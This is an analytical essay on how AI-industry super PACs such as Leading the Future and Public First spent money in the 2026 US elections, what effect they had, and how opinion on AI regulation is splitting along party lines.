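Advertising on other subjects works because it reaches both voters, who see a message about immigration or a candidate's honesty, and politicians, who know who paid for it and why. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and its advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's total for that year at $200 million, and notes that Congress then passed a law the cryptocurrency industry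 wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a public tally of the network's money. Its super PACs include Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, described an early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. It called him a "Trump conservative" and referred to American technology investment and the race with China, but did not mention AI directly. Gober won his primary in March.

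Public First responded to Leading the Future with much the same structure. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said that Leading the Future was warning legislators not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, whereas Public First was promising to support those who did. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that started in June 2026, attacked candidates whom the industry favoured.

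The two large networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC reports that both want some guardrails and protection for children online. They differ most over preemption, but Brad Carson, who leads Public First with the Republican Chris Stewart, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Leading the Future says it supports the weakened version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed.

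### Who spent what

Published totals for outside spending differ because they count different things. The narrowest measure is independent expenditures, which are money a group spends to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Super PACs have to report these to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two when they are made shortly before an election. Wider totals can include staff, gifts to other groups, state races and advertising about policy.

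Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg article published just after the election and republished by NDTV Profit. Citation Needed's November tally of federal filings puts the network's independent expenditures at $37.3 million across 50 races. The network had announced commitments of $140 million, but its super PACs raised $80.8 million, according to the filings. Its non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to publish how much it raised.

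The gap is wider for Public First. Bloomberg's figure of more than $63 million came from the group itself. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. HR NEWS (2026) adds $1.1 million in general election spending by Public First up to 26 October. A week before the vote, its reported spending on candidates was therefore about $24 million, well under half of what it later claimed.

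Some of the difference could be spending in the final week, and $3 million went to another committee that supported Scott Wiener. Policy advertising probably explains much of the rest. Scripps News reported in September that Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, whose money is not for elections. That left about $40 million for elections. Unless the group raised much more in the autumn, its $63 million must include advertising that it does not treat as election spending. Public First outspent Leading the Future by its own count, but Leading the Future was ahead in the candidate spending that both networks reported to the FEC.

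Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives Guardrails Alliance's two largest efforts, which complete the table.

| Network | Aim | Main known funders | Spending | Results in races for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | National rules that override stricter state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | At least $54 million (Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit); $37.3 million in independent expenditures (Citation Needed) | 41 of 48 candidates won (Bloomberg) |
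| Public First | Stricter federal rules, with state laws in force until Congress passes them | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Over $63 million (its own figure, in NDTV Profit); about $24 million on candidates by 26 October (from Sledge, UA.News and HR NEWS) | 10 of 17 candidates won (Bloomberg) |
| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat candidates whom the AI industry supports | Technology workers, unions and parents | Over $2 million against two candidates (Daily Caller News Foundation) | Both lost |

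Bloomberg published its count while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the final number of winners may differ slightly from 41.

### The Manhattan primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores's race in New York's 12th district, where Congressman Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per head of any in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

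Leading the Future made Bores its first target. It began advertising against him in December 2025, seven weeks after he entered the race, and warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Later advertisements attacked him over immigration, tying him to the work that his former employer, the data company Palantir, does for the immigration agency ICE, which buys its software. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future.

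The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and sources largely agree on that figure. Estimates of the spending for him vary much more. HR NEWS, using FEC filings, reports that Public First's network spent $13.2 million, while Bloomberg puts Public First's spending at $15 million. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers several pro-safety super PACs, including Public First's. None of these totals includes what Bores's own campaign raised.

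On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35.0%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11%. In his victory speech Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, and he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

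Leading the Future's $8.2 million did not get it a friendlier vote from this district, so its attack on Bores makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. CNBC reports that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed. It did not oppose Lasher, although his name was on the same bill.

### Deterrence, backlash or local politics

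Leading the Future's supporters can say that the warning worked. Bores, the industry's best-known opponent in a state legislature, ran for Congress and lost, and other legislators may not study why. In his concession speech, Bores said that some of the world's most powerful people had wanted to make an example of him.

Bores's allies say the attack backfired by making him famous and giving him rich opponents to run against. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that wants AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin also took the network's failure to celebrate the result as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. But the network may just have had little to celebrate, given Lasher's views.

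Calvin's comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most little-known candidates poll badly in their first weeks. Neyman's guesses from the day Bores launched his campaign are a slightly better baseline. They were ten points too low for Bores and four points too low for Lasher. Sympathy over the attacks could explain why Bores did better than Neyman expected, but so could the $13 million or more that other groups spent praising him.

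The local explanation is that Lasher won because he was the stronger candidate in that district. Hochul, Nadler and Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and Bloomberg also put $10 million into supporting him. Lasher was the favourite before the AI money arrived, and his vote share was close to what Neyman had predicted.

This explains the result best, because it doesn't require either network to have had a large effect. It is still possible that $8.2 million of attacks lost Bores the last four points. But his AI supporters outspent his AI opponents by at least $5 million, so if a dollar spent for him did as much as a dollar spent against him, the AI money helped him overall. Blaming the industry for his defeat means assuming that attacks persuade voters much better than praise does, which this race can neither confirm nor rule out.

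### An earlier defeat in Oregon

People worried about global catastrophes had already tried to elect one of their own. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had helped found an AI governance centre, ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th district, mainly on preventing pandemics. Many of his donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to support him. Flynn finished second of nine candidates, with about half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas.

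A supporter published some lessons from Flynn's campaign straight after the vote. Flynn had no political record for voters to check, so they had to guess why one rich man wanted him elected, and many guessed it was about cryptocurrency. He had grown up in the area but had only recently moved back, and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections. Local politicians worked against him. His links to effective altruism, which some had feared would lose him the election, hardly came up. The supporter thought a few years in local office would have prevented most of these problems.

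Another lesson was that even odds don't necessarily mean a close race. A betting market had given Flynn and Salinas about 50% each, and some donors took this to mean that a few votes could decide the outcome. But odds can also be even because nobody knows who is ahead. If the likely outcomes are a large win or a large loss, a few more votes are very unlikely to change the result.

A Democratic organiser from the district was harsher, saying that some television programmes had carried three of Flynn's advertisements an hour, yet voters still asked her what he had done. FEC records showed fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside his family, compared with over 750 for Salinas. The organiser put the cost at $1,200 per vote and thought Flynn's supporters could have achieved more for pandemic policy by talking to Salinas.

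Unlike Flynn, Bores held local office and had a legislative record and a law on the subject his donors cared about. He came far closer to winning, which fits the published lessons, though he also faced a different electorate and a divided field. In both races, outside money made the candidate's donors an issue, and the candidate lost to a rival with stronger support from the local party.

### Winners and losers in other races

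Public First's strongest case for having changed a result is the North Carolina primary in which Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. One of Public First's super PACs spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee, which could have mattered in such a close race, but incumbents like her usually win. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and promised after the election to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from developers. How much the spending gained also depends on what Allam would have done about AI in the same seat.

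Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco gave AI safety donors a champion in Congress. Public First's network spent about $3.5 million on the race, but he might well have won without it, because he had represented the city in the state Senate since 2016 and voters already knew him.

Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th district after making his work on state AI law central to his campaign. The state's main AI law deals with discrimination when companies use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing, so his record is weak evidence of how he would treat catastrophic risk. A Republican had won the district by less than one percentage point in 2024, so almost any Democrat would have had a good chance there in a landslide year. If Public First made a difference, it was therefore probably in the primary.

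In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Reported totals differ, partly because the network used two committees. The Daily Caller News Foundation's figure of just over $2 million covers only American Mission. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists another $2.51 million from Building the Future, a super PAC that began advertising in mid-October to help candidates who favour data centres. Bloomberg counted more than $4.1 million in all, Miller and colleagues $4.8 million and Citation Needed $5.2 million. Citation Needed's total is probably the most complete because it includes later filings.

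Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But many other Republicans also lost that night, and the network started spending on her race only when her seat was already in danger. Her defeat is therefore weak evidence that the advertising was ineffective.

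Leading the Future's clearest disappointment was Byron Donalds of Florida, a winning candidate who benefited from its advertisements and then supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, also called for federal guardrails. Neither had made a binding promise in return, and politicians owe an interest group less once they have won and no longer need its help.

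Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman from California whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. The industry's opponents can use Gomez's defeat as a warning, just as the industry can use Bores's, but neither side has shown that its money decided the result.

### Why they left contested general elections

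Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections, 31% of it in competitive races, and most of that was for Graham. Public First had spent nothing on general elections until a few days earlier.

Leading the Future still had money. Its first-quarter report to the FEC listed $51.1 million in cash at the end of March (Leading the Future, 2026), and its network had $34 million in October. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the AI industry had realised how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said AI companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres. This unpopularity may well have made some candidates less willing to accept the industry's help.

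But unpopularity can't explain why Public First stayed away too, because most voters agree with it about regulation. Two other reasons apply to both networks. A vote is usually cheaper to win in a primary, and, according to UA.News, Leading the Future considered primaries the better place to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI.

The second is that both networks want allies in both parties. In a safe Democratic district, a fund can help a Democrat in the primary without upsetting Republicans, who expect to lose the seat anyway. In a contested general election, supporting a Democrat means helping to take a seat from Republicans, and perhaps control of the chamber. A group that wants 60 votes in the Senate has good reason to avoid that. Public First made an exception in San Francisco, where Republicans had no chance of winning the seat in November because Wiener's opponent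 was also a Democrat.

In Florida's 25th district, for example, Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, during the primaries. Public First's network spent more than $850,000 to help Scott Singer win the Republican nomination. Both networks had done most of their spending by the time the two candidates faced each other in a hotly contested general election, which Moskowitz won.

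### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in September 2025. He had planned to give another $25 million but backed out in September 2026. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees had objected strongly after the Bores race. OpenAI was competing for researchers, many of whom care about AI safety, while its president was paying to defeat Bores, one of the few legislators who had written an AI safety law.

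This decision concerned only the AI network. Brockman had separately given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to Singh's *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (2026). The two gifts make up the $50 million in political donations that Miller and colleagues attribute to the couple.

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesman in mid-October that he would not give to it again. He also started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. These withdrawals are better evidence of a backlash than the Bores result, because the network lost an expected gift three times as large as everything it had spent against Bores.

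It chose not to spend tens of millions of dollars it had, so losing the gift did not force it out of any race in 2026. The loss could matter more in 2028, when Leading the Future says it will spend again. If employees can stop an executive's donation, AI companies may also have to consider their own staff when deciding how hard to fight a law.

### What win rates hide

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, and Public First's won 59%. This gap is a poor measure of the groups' relative effectiveness, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who were likely to win without its help. Many of them had little record on AI.

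Here is an invented pair of funds whose money has no effect at all:

- One fund backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who have a 50% chance. It can expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners out of 48.
- The other backs five candidates with a 90% chance and 12 with a 45% chance. It can expect 4.5 + 5.4, or about 10 winners out of 17.

These results are almost identical to the real ones. The real win rates are therefore compatible with the money having had no effect, though the example doesn't prove that it had none.

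The national swing distorts the figures too. CNBC found that by July, candidates supported by Public First had won 10 of 11 primaries, all but Bores's. In November Public First's record fell to 10 of 17, partly because Republicans it had helped to win nominations then lost to Democrats. Democrats reached 260 House seats and Republicans lost nine Senate seats, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. In such a year, a fund that supports both parties will lose many of its Republicans however much it spends.

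To measure its effect, a fund would need to compare candidates it supported with equally promising ones it did not. It could list 40 primary candidates it would be willing to support and choose 20 of them at random. But comparing wins between groups that small would show very little, because detecting a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to 60% would take about 390 candidates in each group, far more than either network backs.

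Comparing vote shares reveals more than counting wins. If candidates' results typically differ from the forecast by 10 percentage points, a comparison of two groups of 20 candidates could reliably detect an effect of about 9 points. That is a large effect for advertising, so the fund would have to repeat the lottery over several elections and combine the results. It would learn faster by randomly varying its advertising between parts of the same district, where the candidates and the national mood are the same. Neither network has published such a test. A fund that wants to frighten politicians has reason not to run one, because a published finding of no effect would weaken the threat.

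### Whether fear changes votes

People who study or oppose the industry's spending mostly expect it to influence Congress. Paul Jorgensen, a political scientist who researches campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the spending would certainly affect how members vote. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that seeks stricter election law, told Scripps News that the industry would benefit from it once the new Congress took office. These predictions are untested because the members elected in November have not yet voted on anything.

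The usual precedent is Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the stablecoin law in 2025, less than a year after the crypto industry had helped defeat Sherrod Brown, and some may have feared the same treatment. But the president and the Republican leadership also wanted that law, and few voters had an opinion on stablecoins. A senator who gives in to the AI industry has to explain it to voters who largely want more regulation. Brown's defeat is also a less frightening example now that he has returned to the Senate two years later, after a campaign in which he used public anger about data centres.

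Who has reason to be afraid also depends on how targets are chosen. Suppose an attack lowers a member's chance of re-election by 5 percentage points:

- If 200 members vote for an AI safety law and the industry attacks two of them, each faces a 1% chance of attack. The expected loss is 0.05 percentage points, too small to influence a vote.
- If the industry usually attacks whoever wrote the law, the author might face a 50% chance of attack, and an expected loss of 2.5 points.

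On these invented numbers, the bill's author risks 50 times as much as a colleague who just votes for it. The Manhattan race followed this pattern, since Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act's sponsor and ignored a co-sponsor. The spending could therefore discourage legislators from writing ambitious AI bills while having little effect on how they vote. It could also lead authors to negotiate with the industry first, which is how Kovacevich understands the warning. Researchers couldn't detect this effect in voting records, because authors would weaken their bills before any vote.

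Public First can make it less risky for a legislator to write a bill like Bores's. He had at least $13 million in outside support, so others considering such a bill might expect help as well as attacks. The prospect of help is credible only if the group keeps making such large efforts, and Kovacevich doubts that another contest on this scale is coming soon.

Legislators' actions since June show little sign of widespread fear. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won. He says he will keep working on AI. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in the month the first advertisements against Bores appeared, but she already had other reasons to do so.

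Researchers could test this better in the new Senate, where some members will face voters in 2028 and others not until 2032. They could match senators from the two groups by party, state and past support for AI rules, then count how many in each group become lead sponsors of AI safety bills. If fewer of those up in 2028 become lead sponsors, but they vote for the bills just as often, fear of the industry's money would be a good explanation.

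## Keeping the issue from belonging to one party

Leading the Future and Public First each spent money to help candidates in both parties, because a federal AI law will need votes from both. Those votes are harder to win once voters associate an issue with one party. By November 2026 AI was becoming more partisan, though it was still far less so than climate change.

Issues usually become partisan after leaders of the two parties take opposite positions. Few people have time to study policy, so many take their views from politicians they already trust. *Follow the Leader?* (Gabriel Lenz, 2012) used repeated surveys of the same voters and found that they more often adopted their favourite politician's view than switched to a politician who shared theirs. Activists and donors then gather in the party that agrees with them. They vote in primaries and pay for campaigns, so candidates who depart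 from the party's position struggle to win nominations.

People follow their party less when they think the parties are close together. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) summarises an experiment by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus in which participants moved towards their party's stance only when the researchers presented the parties as polarised. Otherwise, participants tended to side with the stronger argument. If public opinion on AI follows the same pattern, a good argument for testing models will persuade fewer people once the parties have split on the issue.

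### How climate change became a Democratic issue

George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. As late as 1998, Gallup found that a little under half of Democrats and a little under half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In early 2020, Pew found that 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans wanted climate change to be a top priority for the president and Congress.

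Political leaders took sides on climate change before the public did. In late 1997 President Clinton's administration promoted the Kyoto treaty on emissions, and Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after that effort. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Activists later divided by party too, and in 2010 Representative Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary.

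Republican leaders did not have to attack climate science for their voters to turn against it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage for *Party Cues in the News* (2021) and found that Democrats' statements on climate were more common and more consistent than Republicans'. They argue that Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction to Democrats. This should worry AI campaigners, because a Democratic champion who speaks about AI every week might put off Republicans even if no Republican leader replies.

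Republicans were once more worried about AI than Democrats, but this has since reversed. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of each party that is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
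| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but it hardly changed among moderates in either party. Strong partisans tend to know best where their leaders stand, so it looks like people are following them. President Trump's return to office can't fully explain the Republican decline, because Republican concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, before he took office again.

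The parties' relative position on AI shifted by 20 points in three years, while the gap on climate grew by about 35 points in ten years. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but opinion on AI is dividing along party lines at least as quickly as opinion on climate did.

AI differs from climate change in ways that may slow a partisan split. Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were, and some of the best-known Republicans still want restrictions. Climate policy threatened coal, oil and gas jobs concentrated in states that vote Republican, whereas AI threatens jobs everywhere and its largest developers are based in California. The AI industry also isn't firmly aligned with either party, though that is changing. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12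 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

### How far apart the parties are

The gap between the parties depends heavily on what pollsters ask. In a poll of 2,545 adults reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction from AI. The Miami Herald reported responses by party to the AI Policy Institute's June question about formally reviewing models before release. Fox News (2026) asked in May whether protecting the public interest should come first. The Conversation (2026) gives party figures for the August survey on local data centres, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* gives them for NBC's exit poll.

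| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules should put the public interest first (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Support formal review of models before release (Miami Herald, June) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
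| Oppose a data centre in their community (The Conversation, August) | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH, October) | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (MeriTalk, November) | 65% | 39% | 26 |

The parties are closest on general protections and furthest apart when a question touches on Trump's government, data centres or an election. The 54% of Republicans who say the government does too little are criticising a president of their own party, which makes the figure more impressive. Democrats can make the same criticism easily. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. More Democrats trusted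 the European Union than the United States to do so.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about some of what an AI law should contain. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Campaigners who want an international treaty therefore face a larger party gap than those who want domestic testing.

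Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In an October AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. An October poll by The Pulse of NH found that 49% distrusted both parties, 26% trusted Democrats more and 19% trusted Republicans more. The two parties had been roughly level in April.

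Democrats have gained more on data centres than on AI itself. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a poll of battleground voters in which neither party led on data centres in August, but Democrats led by 21 points on election day. Climate Power, which released the figures, campaigns for clean energy and has reason to publicise them. It also reports that Democrats paid for $234 million of the $311 million in advertising that mentioned AI data centres. If voters heard about the issue mainly from Democrats, they could easily come to see it as a Democratic issue.

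### Why a two-to-one vote may have moved nobody

Voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor went about two to one for Democrats. The same split would appear if Democrats rated the issue higher and nobody changed their vote because of it, so it doesn't show that AI won Democrats many votes.

Imagine 100 voters, 55 of them Democrats and 45 Republicans, who all vote for their own party. Now apply the exit poll's figures:

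- 65% of the 55 Democrats call the issue crucial or major, which is about 36 people, and all of them vote Democratic.
- 39% of the 45 Republicans do the same, which is about 18 people, and all of them vote Republican.

The result is 36 to 18, or two to one, although AI changed none of the 100 votes. The example leaves out independents, whose votes AI could have changed more easily.

Survey researchers writing in The Conversation found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than the raw split, but they asked about both in a single survey, so some respondents may have decided to vote Democratic first and then picked up opposition to data centres from the candidates they liked, as Lenz's work would predict.

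Only about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat in 2026, compared with 5% in 2024, according to The National Memo's *Poll: Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave'* (2026). Prices also explain much of the Democratic vote. About two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of those voted Democratic, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). To find out whether worry about AI also changes votes, researchers would need to interview the same people early in 2028 and again after the election. They could then see whether people who began more worried about AI changed their votes more often than others with the same party and the same view of the economy.

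### The argument among Republicans

Trump wants to build AI faster. He has called warnings about AI a hoax and says he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. Days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

His supporters' main argument is that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could slow down if they wished, but that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a rule that binds only American companies could help a foreign rival catch up. The Senate made a similar objection in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries such as China.

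Trump's base finds the argument about beating China more persuasive than the country as a whole does. In a CNBC poll described in UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 52% of voters wanted to pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32% wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to continue and 27% wanted a pause. After the election, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had failed where the party most needed it. But Republicans still disagree about the message despite the defeat, and Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Republican from Texas, still put beating China at the centre of his AI policy.

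Republicans who want regulation make their case in conservative terms. Brendan Steinhauser, who managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fears of job losses, rising energy prices and corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs". WYSO reports that Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR in June that Texas, Florida and Utah had been leading efforts to hold technology companies accountable. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, as saying in May that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

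When Chris Stewart, Public First's Republican co-leader, announced two super PACs with Brad Carson, he said, "This isn't a partisan issue" (Mishler, 2025, *Former Lawmakers Launch PACs to Push AI Safeguards*). He argued that government had already failed to act on other new technologies, and described the question as whether anyone would oversee "the most powerful technology ever created".

These Republicans have an audience. The Pulse of NH reports that 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 49% of other Republicans did, and they make up about four in ten of the party. A campaign that attacks Trump to rally Democrats risks losing these non-MAGA Republicans.

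Some conservatives fear regulators more than they fear AI. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes Trump's veto because it will block broad regulation and leave room for narrow laws. The institute worries that a president with power to shut down models would use it against companies he disliked. It wants a clear definition of catastrophic risk and a requirement that officials defend any shutdown before a judge. Supporters of AI safety could accept both conditions in many cases, though a court hearing might take too long in an emergency.

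### Should one party own the issue?

Some Democrats want their party to own AI as an issue. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for her party to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar agreed. The argument for this strategy is that a party known for an issue has a reason to deliver on it. Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) partly supports this argument. Egan found that parties pass more laws and spend more money on issues they own, but that they also pay less attention to public opinion on those issues because they are answering to their activists.

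Opponents of the strategy can count votes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) gives the numbers needed to override a veto as 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat votes for an AI bill, it still needs:

- 4 Republican senators to end debate
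- 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override Trump's veto.

The history of climate policy can support arguments both for and against relying on one party. In 2022, after more than a decade of failure, Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Republicans used the same procedure in 2025 to end many of the law's tax credits early. A requirement to test AI models would probably not qualify for this procedure, which is limited to taxes and spending.

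Laws passed by one party sometimes last. The Affordable Care Act passed without Republican votes and survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people stood to lose health insurance. But nobody would notice losing the benefit of a law that prevents a rare disaster, so AI safety rules need support from politicians in both parties more than a welfare programme does.

It makes more sense for one party to own the issue in the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and a Democratic governor whose party controls the legislature can sign an AI law without Republican help. But those laws also need Republican defenders. Some of the senators and governors who helped stop the 2025 ban on state AI laws were Republicans protecting their states' powers. If AI laws come to look like a Democratic project, fewer Republicans may defend them when their party next controls Congress.

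A party can also benefit from an issue without resolving it. In September, WYSO reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait for a majority before acting, although their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was demanding immediate action. They now have a majority but disagree about what to do with it. Their proposals range from national testing standards to federal charters for AI companies, like the ones banks hold, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes, so they may spend two years doing that and then campaign on the issue in 2028.

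### Methods for keeping both parties involved

Campaigners can set up a separate organisation for each party, as Public First and Leading the Future have done with their super PACs. A Republican candidate can then accept help from a committee that doesn't also help Democrats. This protects candidates from embarrassment, but voters may still notice which party's leaders talk about AI.

Using separate messengers lets each audience hear the case from someone it trusts. In September Steve Bannon, a Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke separately at one event in Washington, and both called for restrictions on AI. Engagious's tests also support tailoring the message to each audience, since warnings from technology executives impressed liberals but not conservatives. However, allies who agree on the problem for different reasons may want different laws. Sanders has proposed that the public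 own half of American AI firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, and few conservatives would support that.

A bipartisan bill requires both parties to agree on a text. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers developers of the largest models. It originally offered Democrats federal safety duties and Republicans limits on state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the bill under which more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The National Law Review reports that Democratic proposals now generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Democrats have less reason to give up state laws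 now that they control Congress. But if those laws stand, Republicans who wanted a single national standard have less reason to vote for the bill.

Another sign of strain is that Leading the Future has lost its only named Democratic donor. Several Republicans whom Public First helped to nominate also lost in November, so fewer Republicans in office owe it anything. According to the National Law Review, the bipartisan measures most likely to become law concern children's online safety and AI chip exports. Neither would require American developers to test dangerous models. Chip controls do at least show that concern about China can lead to restrictions on the industry, even though it is also used to argue against them.

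Utah Republican Doug Fiefia is the best example of cooperation that still works. His AI transparency bill passed a House committee without dissent, but stalled after the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "unfixable". In June he beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters had many possible reasons for choosing him, but his quarrel with Trump's administration did not turn most of them against him.

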